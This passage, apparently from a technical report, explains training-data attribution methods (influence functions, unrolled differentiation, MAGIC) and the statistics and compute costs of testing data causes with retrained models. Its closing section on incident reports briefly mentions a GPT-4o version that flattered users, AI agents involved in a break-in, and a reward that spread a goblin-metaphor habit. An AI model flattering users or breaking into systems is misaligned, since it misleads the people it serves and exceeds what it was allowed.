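Influence functions replace the removal with a tiny change. Suppose every example counts equally in the training loss. The researcher calculates how the best-fitting weights would move if one example counted slightly less, then extrapolates in a straight line to the point where it doesn't count at all. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, give the result for N training examples:

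change in weights ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × g.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the removed example, and H is the Hessian, a table of how each part of the gradient changes as each weight changes, which is the curvature of the loss. At the best-fitting weights, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Removing one example upsets this balance, so the weights move until the remaining gradients sum to zero. Greater curvature means a shorter move, which is why the formula uses the inverse of H. Multiplying the change in weights by the gradient of the measured behavior gives the example's influence on that behavior.

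For example, a model might have a single weight, which it outputs as its guess for a number. If the loss is half the squared error, the best weight is the average of the training numbers, and H is 1. If the 100 training numbers average 4 and one of them is 10, the gradient for that one is 4 − 10, or −6. The formula predicts that removing it changes the weight by −6/100, or −0.06. The true change is −0.0606.

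The derivation assumes that there is one best solution and that training finds it. Neither assumption holds for deep networks. Many solutions fit underspecified data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. The formula also ignores when the model trained on each example. A chatbot may have partly forgotten its pretraining text by the end of post-training, but the formula treats its weights as the best fit to the pretraining and post-training data combined. In practice, researchers apply the formula to the final weights from one run. They also have to approximate the Hessian, which for a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries. Two common methods are EK-FAC, which approximates it one layer at a time, and TRAK, which compresses the gradients first.

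The two-weight model shows how badly extrapolation can fail. Suppose its data include the example (1, 0) with target 1 as well as examples with equal inputs. Every run then ends with weights that fit all the data perfectly, so the gradient for each example is zero and the formula predicts that removing (1, 0) would change nothing, but one run in five would fail without it. The prediction is correct if the example's influence on training is only reduced, because even a small influence determines the final weights if training lasts long enough. Only complete removal makes the result depend on the starting weights.

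### Following the updates of one run

Unrolled differentiation doesn't assume that training reached a best solution. Instead, it follows the updates that a particular run made. The researcher keeps a running estimate, called the response, of how far the current weights would have moved if the example had been absent. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give a rule for updating it, which in simplified form is

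new response = (1 − step size × curvature) × old response + (step size / batch size) × g.

The last term applies only when the batch contains the example. The first term describes how later training alters earlier effects. In the two-weight model, each update on (1, 1) halves any change to the sum of the weights, so less than a thousandth of the change remains after ten more updates. These updates never alter a change to the difference between the weights. In a deep network, the curvature can also be negative in some directions, and later updates then amplify changes in those directions.

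Exact unrolling needs a lot of memory or computation. According to Bae and colleagues, nobody had used it on a network with more than 300,000 weights before their work. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each, so it needs only about six checkpoints. It can also estimate how removing data from one stage of training, such as pretraining, would affect a model that later went through another stage.

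To check such estimates, researchers usually calculate the linear datamodeling score:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. For each subset, predict the model's behavior by adding up the influences of the examples left out.
3. Train a model on each subset and measure its behavior.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Bae and colleagues tested models with 560,000 to 120 million weights, using 100 subsets per task and averaging the measurements over 5 to 100 seeds per subset. SOURCE scored higher than influence functions on nearly all tasks. Its advantage was clearest when training had stopped early or had used two datasets one after the other. Because the measurements were averaged over seeds, the scores support type-level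 claims but don't test whether a method can predict what one particular model would have done.

### Changes in the run distribution

An average over seeds can hide other effects of the data. Distributional data attribution, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues introduced, asks how the whole run distribution would change. If μ is the distribution of the measured behavior over runs with an example and μ′ is the distribution without it, then

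distributional influence = Δ(μ, μ′),

where Δ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. Suppose that four runs on all the data give results of 4, 5, 5 and 6. Without example P, they give 5, 6, 6 and 7, and without example Q they give 2, 5, 5 and 8.

| Version of Δ | Calculation | Removing P | Removing Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | difference between the averages | 1 | 0 |
| Variance | increase in variance after removal | 0 | 4 |
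| Wasserstein | typical distance results must move to turn one distribution into the other | 1 | 1.41 |

The Wasserstein version sorts both sets of results from lowest to highest, pairs them in that order, and takes the square root of the average squared gap within each pair. It reflects changes in both the average and the spread.

If the behavior is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the mean version is p − q, the difference in failure rates that a type-level claim is about. The other versions then add no information, because the failure rate determines the whole distribution, but they matter for graded behaviors. In the earlier example of a regulator's limit on non-refusals, 28 percent of models exceeded the limit. If removing some documents doubled the standard deviation without changing the mean, 39 percent would exceed it.

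Mlodozeniec and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional regression, in which networks fit a curve to a set of points. Removing point 30 shifted the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing point 31 shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, and point 31 had the largest Wasserstein influence. Point 31 had kept predictions similar across runs, as the example (1, 0) does in the two-weight model. An investigator who ranked examples by their effect on the average could have overlooked point 31.

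The researchers estimated such effects without retraining on the reduced data. They trained several models on the full data, used unrolled differentiation to predict how each would change if trained on the reduced data, and compared the predicted models with the originals. They then checked the predictions by retraining. For a network with about 34,000 weights that predicted the strength of concrete, retraining gave results closer to the predictions than to the original models' results. For a network with about 570,000 weights that classified handwritten digits, they instead used influence functions to choose training images whose removal should reduce the variance with little effect on the average, and retraining confirmed this.

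They also ranked 20 random removals, each of a tenth of the data, using 50 seeds per removal. The two removals that most changed the average were rarely the two that most changed the variance, with an overlap of 8 percent for concrete and 11 percent for digits, about what chance would give. Only unrolled differentiation predicted how these removals changed the variance at all well. Influence functions did not, yet the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence-function formula as training continues, except for changes in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require a single best solution.

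The procedure predicts what each run would have done without the example, which is the missing outcome in the table of four groups of runs. But the checks compare whole sets of results, not individual runs. A method could correctly predict failure rates of 60 and 30 percent and still be wrong about which models would have passed. So these checks also support only type-level claims.

### How seed noise limits the checks

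Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the retraining results in earlier studies were too noisy to show whether influence functions worked. Those studies had found that influence functions could not predict the result of removing a single example, and some researchers took this as evidence that the method was broken. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested single removals on the Concrete dataset, the predictions had almost no correlation with the results of individual retrained models, but the correlation approached 90 percent when they averaged the results over hundreds of seeds per removal.

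A short calculation shows why so many are needed. Suppose the true effects of different removals have a standard deviation of s, and changing the seed adds noise with a standard deviation of n. If the researcher averages R seeds per removal, even a perfect prediction has an expected correlation of only about

1 / √(1 + n² / (R × s²)).

When the noise is ten times as large as the effects, the correlation is 0.10 with one seed, 0.71 with 100 and 0.89 with 400. A low score from a few retrained models could therefore reflect either a bad method or a small effect. Removing larger groups of examples makes the effects bigger and the check takes less compute, but passing it doesn't show that a method works for single documents.

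### Fixing the randomness

The investigator with one failed model wants to know what that model would have done. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, explain why methods that predict averages can't tell her. If a method makes one prediction for each dataset, its average squared error over runs is

(prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcomes.

Suppose 30 percent of runs without X fail, and count a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. The best possible prediction is 0.3, which makes the first term zero, but the second term is still 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Better knowledge of the data can't reduce the second term, because the data are the same in all these runs.

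Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the initial weights, the data order and all other randomness. They call this single-model attribution. Their method, MAGIC, works backward from the finished model through every update and adds up each example's contribution to the measured behavior. This gives the exact rate at which the behavior would change if an example counted slightly less. Estimating the effect of removing the example entirely still requires a straight-line extrapolation from that rate.

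MAGIC also defines "without X" as setting the removed documents' contribution to zero and leaving every batch otherwise unchanged. In the earlier example of six shuffled documents, this means keeping the original batches with a gap where C had been. The resulting token-level estimate is for that one way of removing X.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the data, MAGIC's predictions agreed almost perfectly with the results of retraining. The table compares their results with those in *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), which tested the method on small language models trained from scratch.

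| Study | What the researchers trained | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, an image classifier | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, a language model, in fine-tuning | 0.97 |
| Lee and colleagues | 86 million weights, all of pretraining | 0.17 and 0.22 (two seeds) |
| Lee and colleagues | 86 million weights, 25 updates | 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million weights, 100 updates at four stages | 0.86 to 0.99 |

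Older methods reached only 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, and it was clearly lower when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20 percent.

The high correlations are evidence that removing data does not always change the outcome unpredictably, because if it did, a sum of separate effects could not predict the results. In these settings, a claim about what one model's loss would have been without certain examples can therefore be definite and testable.

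However, MAGIC requires smooth training, in which a small change to the data has a proportionate effect. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures aren't smooth and must be modified first. One workaround is to start attribution after a few hundred updates, which skips the chaotic early part of training but ignores the data used there. If the developer didn't use a smooth procedure to train the failed model, results from a modified procedure may not apply to it.

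### When the whole run is too long

Lee and colleagues trained their models on equal parts of web text and made-up arithmetic. They tested them on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in the training data. When MAGIC's calculation covered the whole run of 30,518 updates, nearly 45 percent of the scores came out infinite or undefined. The calculation works backward through the updates, and its running total grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent at each one. Even 0.4 percent compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over the run, and a 32-bit number can't exceed about 3 × 10³⁸.

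Limiting the size of the running total made all the scores finite but not accurate. With only 12 removals per seed, the correlations of 0.17 and 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The method worked well over short stretches of training, but those scores describe the effect of removing data on the model at the end of the stretch, up to 100 updates later, not on the finished model.

A text block's score in one run also gave almost no information about its effect in another. When the researchers scored the same blocks with different seeds, batch sizes or optimization methods, the rank correlations between the scores were only −0.01 to 0.09. An investigator who correctly concludes that a block harmed her model could therefore be wrong to expect it to harm other models.

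Patterns across whole categories of data did carry over. Arithmetic problems with worked solutions appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 percent of blocks, at more than twice the rate expected from their share of the corpus. Someone who looked only at the harmful list might have recommended deleting them. When Lee and colleagues deleted them and continued training with three seeds, the models solved none of the 200 problems. Models trained after an equal number of random blocks were removed solved 148 on average. The worked solutions used the same format as the test, so part of this effect may come from the format rather than the arithmetic. Still, retraining without the category showed that this type of data helped on these problems, which the scores for individual blocks had left unclear.

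### When attribution is worth the cost

Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each behavior measured. An investigator who suspects one document and can repeat the run exactly would use less compute by training once without it. Attribution is more useful when there are thousands of suspect documents, because one calculation scores every document. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed to study many behaviors by running the backward calculation on mixtures of behaviors and estimating the separate scores from the results. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

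Adding up scores can also mislead when sources duplicate one another. In the earlier case of two batches with the same bad advice, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both can have an influence near zero. Adding them would give the wrong prediction that removing both also changes nothing. The usual check removes data at random, which rarely takes out every copy, so a high score on it does not rule out this error.

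### Models with removable parts

A developer can design a model before training so that an investigator can later remove the influence of one data source. Suppose there are four sources, A to D. The developer trains six separate networks, one on each pair of sources, and averages their predictions. To remove A, the investigator switches off the three networks trained on it, leaving those trained on B and C, B and D, and C and D. The average prediction of these three is an ablation-based counterfactual, which is obtained by disabling parts of a model instead of retraining it.

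Removing a network from the combined model involves no extrapolation or new random choices, because the remaining networks already exist. It therefore gives a definite answer to a token-level question about the combined model. But it doesn't show what a single network trained on B, C and D together would have done.

Switching off half the networks also changes the model in other ways. For example, B now contributes to two networks out of three instead of three out of six. The investigator should therefore also remove B, C and D in turn, to see whether the failure disappears whichever source she removes. The method can't be applied to an ordinary model after it has failed, and it gives wrong answers if all six networks start from a base model that was already trained on A.

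### Larger language models

Researchers can apply influence functions to much larger models than they can retrain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite a case where influence functions were used on a language model with 52 billion weights. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of attribution methods without retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights, on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. They used three seeds for each version of the data and measured how many of the right documents each method ranked at the top.

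TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but less than 10 percent when 50 documents did. EK-FAC fell from 70 percent to 45 percent. Simple word matching did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the standard loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the token's gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, so a token predicted with 99 percent confidence contributes very little, even if it states the fact in question. Averaging over a long document dilutes its contribution further. When they removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark that does use retraining, removing the factor improved all three methods they tested.

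A method can correctly identify a document that states a fact without predicting what the model would do if that document were removed. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one would probably change little. Only retraining can test such a prediction, and Yu and colleagues call retraining computationally prohibitive for large models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports retraining from scratch to check its method, but for only four test samples. Influence scores for documents in a frontier model's pretraining data can help researchers choose what to test, but these checks don't establish how often such scores are right.

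## How many training runs a test needs, and what frontier developers can afford

An investigator can use influence scores to find documents that may have caused a failure, but to confirm that they did, she has to train models with and without them. The number of runs she needs depends mainly on how much the documents change the failure rate.

### Comparing two failure rates

Take the earlier example, in which 60 percent of runs fail with X and 30 percent fail without it. The investigator trains n models with X and n without it, all from fresh seeds, and compares the shares that fail. Because of chance, the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of

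√([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n).

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time, which here means about 1.96 standard deviations. Researchers also usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80 percent power. The true difference then has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or about 2.8 in total. Setting p − q equal to 2.8 standard deviations and solving for n gives

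n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

| Failure rate with X | Failure rate without X | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 40 |
| 20% | 5% | 73 |
| 30% | 20% | 291 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,316 |

The formula is approximate, and an exact test would need about a fifth more runs in the first two cases. Rare failures take the most runs to study. Removing X halves the failure rate in both the first row and the last, but the last needs almost 60 times as many runs.

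If the developer already knows from many earlier runs that 60 percent fail with X, about 21 runs without X are enough, instead of 80 in total. Testing several possible causes takes more runs. An investigator who tests ten data sources at the 5 percent level has a good chance of blaming one that had no effect. A common correction is to test each source at the 0.5 percent level, which takes 67 runs per group. She would need 737 runs for ten groups that each leave out one source and one group that leaves out nothing.

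Even a successful test leaves much uncertain about the one model that failed. Suppose 24 of 40 runs fail with X and 12 of 40 fail without it. The estimated lower bound on the probability of necessity is then 0.5, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.14 to 0.71. The investigator can say that X makes failures more common, but she would need more runs and a larger effect to say that X was probably necessary for this failure.

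### A few clean reruns

Suppose she can afford only one rerun without X, and it passes. If X matters and the failure rate without it is 30 percent, the rerun had a 70 percent chance of passing. If X is irrelevant and the failure rate is still 60 percent, it had a 40 percent chance. A pass is therefore 1.75 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. Someone who considered the two explanations equally likely beforehand should now be 64 percent confident that X matters.

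Six clean reruns in a row would raise the odds that X matters to about 29 to 1. But even if X does matter, all six would pass only 12 percent of the time. Each failure would halve the odds.

Reruns that all pass also put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is r, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limit is the value of r that makes this chance 5 percent.

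| Clean reruns | Highest failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three clean reruns without X are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 60 percent, the same as with X. Three runs on each side are also too few for a direct comparison. If all three runs with X fail and all three without it pass, chance alone would produce a split this extreme, in one direction or the other, 10 percent of the time. With four runs on each side, this falls to 3 percent. A significant result therefore takes at least eight runs, four on each side, even when every run with X fails and every run without it passes.

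### Why thousands of answers do not replace runs

An investigator who can't afford more training runs can't make up for it by testing her existing models more thoroughly. In the refusal study, Chang and colleagues collected 64,240 answers per model, enough that random sampling adds an error of at most 0.2 percentage points to a model's overall non-refusal rate. But a single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points, and more answers would not have reduced this difference.

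For R models with m answers each, the typical error in estimating a recipe's average is roughly

√(run variance / R + answer variance / (R × m)).

Increasing m shrinks only the second term. If the question is about the recipe, ten models with 100 answers each give a typical error of about 1.9 points, compared with 3.4 points for one model with 64,240 answers, more than 64 times as many in total. To find out how often one released model fails, a tester needs answers from that model.

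Researchers often report a confidence interval calculated from a single model. This interval reflects how many questions the tester asked and doesn't reliably show the range of results that other runs would give, though it is easily mistaken for that range. For the ten models that Madaan and colleagues pretrained, the single-model interval was wider than the variation between runs on most benchmarks. In the refusal study, it would have been far too narrow, at about 0.4 points either way when runs varied by nearly 7.

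Checkpoints from one run have the same problem. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, improves later pretraining on ordinary text. The paper counts a gain as stable if its average over the second half of training exceeds its standard deviation across checkpoints from that period. These checkpoints share their initial weights and most of their training history, so a gain from a lucky run can look stable throughout.

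Their stronger evidence comes from repeating the comparison in different settings. They trained models of three sizes on four data mixtures, and the warm-up improved average scores by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations. Scores got clearly worse in only one. This is a good way to use a limited number of runs to test whether an effect holds generally. It gives less information about any one combination, because they ran nearly all of them only once.

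### Graded measures

A pass-or-fail result discards information that could reduce the number of runs. In the earlier example of a regulator's limit, about 28 percent of models failed with X and 7 percent without it, so a comparison of passes and failures would take about 50 runs per group. The average non-refusal rates were 3 points apart, with a standard deviation of 3.44 points between runs, so a comparison of the averages takes

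n = 7.85 × 2 × 3.44² / 3² ≈ 21.

Comparing averages saves more runs as failures become rarer. If the limit were 57 percent instead of 52, about 2 percent of models would fail with X and 0.2 percent without it. Counting failures would then take about 480 runs per group, but comparing the averages would still take 21.

To infer failure rates from averages, however, the investigator has to assume something about how individual models vary around the average. If X causes one run in 20 to learn a damaging shortcut and has no effect on the others, the average barely changes, and a test based on it would probably miss the problem. Reinforcement learning might well produce such failures.

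A tester can also give each question a graded score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers. Madaan and colleagues divided each benchmark's average score by its standard deviation between runs. For the programming benchmark HumanEval, this ratio was 6.8 when they counted working programs and 124 when they used the probability of a correct one. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of graded scores, because a score that hardly changes for any model also gets a high ratio.

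In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) used a more informative test. They produced the base models that the refusal study started from, and compared the variation between seeds with the variation between data recipes. For many tasks, scoring models by the probability they gave the correct answer, instead of the share of answers they got right, either reduced the variation between seeds or increased the variation between recipes. On two programming benchmarks, small models' accuracy was too low to show which recipes were better, but the probabilities predicted the better of two recipes about 80 percent of the time.

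### The cost of repeated runs

When Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built Pythia, the family of models that van der Wal and colleagues later retrained with new seeds, they considered including repeated runs. In *Pythia*, they estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million and called this "ruinously expensive". Training one copy of the suite, which has eight models, took 136,070 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s. If the estimate covers 25 such copies, it implies about $3 per processor-hour. The table applies that price to 80 runs, the number needed to compare failure rates of 60 and 30 percent.

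| Size of model | A100-hours per run | A100-hours for 80 runs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights | 2,540 | 203,200 | $0.6 million |
| 1.4 billion | 7,120 | 569,600 | $1.7 million |
| 6.9 billion | 33,500 | 2,680,000 | $8 million |
| 12 billion | 72,300 | 5,784,000 | $17 million |

These are 2023 prices for training on 300 billion tokens, without post-training. Later projects have spent their budgets on covering more training setups. Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 hours on H100 processors, a newer generation, to train 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes and 14 sizes with three seeds each. They stopped most of the repeated runs a quarter of the way through, and only the largest models, with one billion weights, have three complete runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues limited their 7-billion-weight tests to one data mixture and one kind of warm-up because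 of compute.

Frontier models take far more computation to train. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token. Each of Madaan and colleagues' models had 7 billion weights and trained on 210 billion tokens, which comes to about 9 × 10²¹ operations. According to Chang and colleagues, each run took about 15,000 A100-hours. The research organization Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is about as much computation as 57,000 of Madaan and colleagues' runs.

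A developer is unlikely to train 80 models of that size to explain one failure. But 1 percent of Grok 4's computation is enough for about 570 of the smaller runs, or seven tests of 80 runs each. Five percent is enough for 80 runs that are each 35 times as large as Madaan and colleagues'. Frontier developers can therefore carry out proper multi-run tests, but only on models far smaller than the ones they sell. For the full-size model, they have to rely on substitutes that need less computation, and each of these addresses a slightly different question.

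### Small proxy models

Many developers compare data recipes on small models and use the winner to train a large one. Magnusson and colleagues tested how often this works by comparing every pair of 25 recipes. They checked whether the recipe that scored better on a small model also had the higher average over three seeds at one billion weights. Their main score was an average over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Comparing models with 150 million weights, which take about 2 percent as much computation, identified the better recipe about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

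Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Small models could predict the better recipe for easy science questions with a tiny fraction of the target model's computation, but for one reading benchmark the predictions were hardly better than chance until the test models used nearly as much computation as the target. The researchers also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes to the large one. None predicted better for the same computation than ranking the recipes at one small size, although extrapolation can in principle detect that one recipe will overtake another.

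Some of the wrong predictions probably come from chance rather than from the difference in model size. For some recipes, the scores of models with one billion weights had standard deviations of up to 2 points between seeds. In the refusal study, comparing recipes using one full-size model each put 23.4 percent of pairs in the wrong order, even though model size did not change.

The 80 percent figure may not apply to a frontier model's failure. In this study, the models with one billion weights took 44 times as much computation as those with 150 million, while Grok 4 took about 700,000 times as much as the largest models in the study. The figure also comes from ordinary benchmarks, where every model gets some questions right, whereas a small model may never show the failure at all. And it covers only which recipe is better, not by how much.

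The relation between data and behavior can also change with model size. Biderman and colleagues tested whether Pythia models answered questions more accurately when the relevant terms had appeared more often in training. A correlation emerged about 45 percent of the way through training in models with at least 2.8 billion weights, but it was largely absent from smaller models. An investigator who had tested only small models would have concluded that the frequency of these terms made little difference. Short runs can also end before a behavior changes. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-weight model that suddenly improved on multiple-choice exam questions after about 800 billion tokens, well past the point where their 7-billion-weight runs had stopped.

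### Branches from a late checkpoint

A developer who has saved checkpoints can restart the original run partway through and change only the later data. Biderman and colleagues used this method to investigate what they call a counterfactual claim, that Pythia would be less biased if its training text had used pronouns differently. They resumed training from a checkpoint with 7 percent of training left, using the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this for models of four sizes, and for the 1.4-billion-weight model they also did it with 21 percent left.

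The preference for stereotyped pronouns fell at every model size. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favoring stereotypes to favoring their opposites. Each branch of that model took about 2,300 processor-hours, compared with 33,500 for the full training run.

Branching comes close to meeting the requirements of Lewis's account of causation if the investigator trains many branches with X and many without it, each with a new data order. Biderman and colleagues trained only one branch for each model and starting point, and relied on agreement between model sizes. Their result also covers only the last part of training, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the first 79 or 93 percent of the text had been different.

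*Similar Models Learn Differently* compared six branches that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining text. After supervised fine-tuning, all six were within about one point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Differences in refusals appeared only in the next stage, preference tuning. Someone who had tested the branches only after fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that the late data made no difference, so an investigator has to take every branch through the whole of post-training.

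When the researchers trained on the same safety text and web text in both orders, the safety text protected refusals only when it came last. The protection was also weaker when the final stretch was a smaller share of training. The 500 million tokens in that stretch were about 1 percent of what the model had seen before the branch. When the researchers branched from a checkpoint at about 4 trillion tokens instead, the same number of tokens was little more than a hundredth of 1 percent, and the effect almost disappeared. Finding no effect in a short branch is therefore weak evidence that larger amounts of the same kind of text had no effect.

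All these branches inherit any peculiarities of the checkpoint they start from. In the main experiment, the three seeds applied only to fine-tuning, preference tuning and testing, so they don't show how much the effect varies between pretraining runs. The researchers did find the effect in a second family of models.

Even branches take a lot of computation for frontier models. Eighty branches that each repeat the last 1 percent of pretraining together take 80 percent as much computation as the original pretraining, not counting any post-training.

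### Edited mid-training data

Mid-training, the short final phase of pretraining on selected material, is a convenient place to test a suspected cause because the data are limited and a developer can edit them directly. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, ran such a test on Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight base model. They had noticed that the model solved more mathematics problems when they supplied the first words of its answer. Starting the answer on a new paragraph with "Okay" raised its accuracy from 42 to 78 percent. In the mid-training data, 83 percent of the artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning began with that word.

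To test whether the data had created this effect, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mid-training mixture. They then retrained from the same checkpoint with the same seed and data order.

| Mid-training data | Opening word supplied | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Chicken" | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Chicken" | 37.2% |
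| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" | 38.3% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the edit gave "chicken" its effect, although the researchers trained only one model on each version and report variation between answers, not between runs. The 35-point change is far larger than the differences between seeds in comparable studies, and they found the same kind of effect in a run with ten times as much data and in a second model, SmolLM3.

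The last row shows why removing a suspected cause can give a confusing result. After the researchers removed "Okay" from mid-training, the model almost never began its answer with the word on its own. The word's probability after a paragraph break fell from 0.15 to about one in two million. But when the researchers supplied the word, the reasoning followed as before. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training, which may explain why its effect survived. So the claim that the edited data taught the model to respond to "chicken" is well supported, but the claim that it would not have responded to "okay" without the mid-training examples is false.

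Another edit had a smaller effect, with weaker evidence. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the data, and accuracy with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6 to 17 percent. But accuracy with "Think step by step" also rose, from 12 to 15 percent, even though the edited data no longer contained that phrase. This 3-point increase may be partly chance, and it gives a rough idea of how much scores can change for reasons unrelated to the phrase being tested. Detecting a 3-point effect would require many repeated runs.

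### Repeating post-training only

Post-training usually takes much less computation than pretraining, so a developer may be able to repeat it dozens of times from the released model's base model. If X entered during post-training, repeating it is the best substitute because it uses the full-size model.

Repeating only post-training also preserves many details of the original model's behavior. Chang and colleagues looked at cases where one jailbreak template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on some model. The order of the two templates reversed 2.2 percent of the time when they changed only the post-training seed, and 25.3 percent of the time with a new pretraining run on the same data. An investigator can therefore learn a lot from repeated post-training about why a particular model is vulnerable to one template.

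When the claim is about the data recipe, the close agreement makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose an investigator repeats post-training ten times from one base model. Going by the refusal study's estimates, the average of her ten non-refusal rates would have a standard error of about 0.7 points as an estimate for that base model. As an estimate for the pretraining recipe, the same average would typically be off by about 2.8 points, because all ten models share a base model that may be unusual. Repeating post-training a hundred times would hardly reduce this error.

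### When the data and the model's state act together

Developers can also use checkpoints to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model's state at the time. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, gives an example. The loss spiked several times during training. Each time, the researchers went back to a checkpoint from shortly before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches, and the loss did not spike again at that point.

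The researchers checked whether the skipped batches contained bad text, as an investigator might conclude. They took the batches from around a spike and trained on them from a different, earlier checkpoint, and no spike occurred.

| State of the model | Batches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the spike | Original | spike |
| Shortly before the spike | Skipped | no spike |
| A different checkpoint | Original | no spike |

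The spike needed both those batches and a model in a particular state. This run's loss would therefore not have spiked without the batches, but it is misleading to say in general that they cause spikes, since the same text was harmless to a model in another state. Removing the text from the next model's corpus might achieve nothing, because other batches could set off a spike when that model reaches a vulnerable state. A developer needs only the first two rows to resume training, but could not have learned from them alone that the spike also depended on the model's state.

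Skipping batches also complicates later investigations. Biderman and colleagues note that the developers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, handled such problems by rewinding and skipping data, which left small undocumented differences in what the models trained on and in what order. An investigator who replayed such a run from the published data would not be repeating the original.

The table sets out what each substitute can support. Estimates of influence are not included, since they need retraining to confirm them.

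| Substitute | What it holds fixed | What it assumes | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs of a small model | Data recipe and, as far as possible, the procedure | X has a similar effect in larger models | X changes how often small models fail, and may do so in large ones |
| Branches from a late checkpoint | Everything before the checkpoint | The part of X that came earlier does not matter | Changing the later data changes how often this run ends in failure |
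| Edited mid-training data | The checkpoint and, if possible, the seed and data order | For removals, that the model had not already learned the behavior | Adding X at this stage produces the behavior, or removing it at this stage prevents it |
| Repeated post-training | The base model | The cause lies in post-training | X in post-training changes how often this base model becomes a failing model |
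| The same batches from another checkpoint | The batches | The other checkpoint is typical of states the model could be in | The data are, or are not, enough to cause the failure without a particular model state |

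## What developers' incident reports establish

Developers sometimes publish an explanation after one of their models misbehaves. OpenAI has done so for a verbal habit, for a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and for a break-in by its AI agents. It does not report training even one pair of models, with and without the suspected cause, in any of these cases. All three explanations are mainly token-level claims about particular models, and they rest on other kinds of evidence, some of it good.

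### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for answers in that style. OpenAI concludes that the reward gave especially high scores to creature metaphors, and that the habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality.

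| Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 percent more common | Correlation |
| The Nerdy setting produced 2.5 percent of answers but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin" | Correlation |
| When OpenAI compared answers to the same task, the Nerdy reward favored those with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of datasets | Audit of the reward |
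| During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions | Correlation |
| Many of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples contained the words | Audit of the data |
| Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting | Intervention on the product |
| OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data | Intervention on training, with no result reported |

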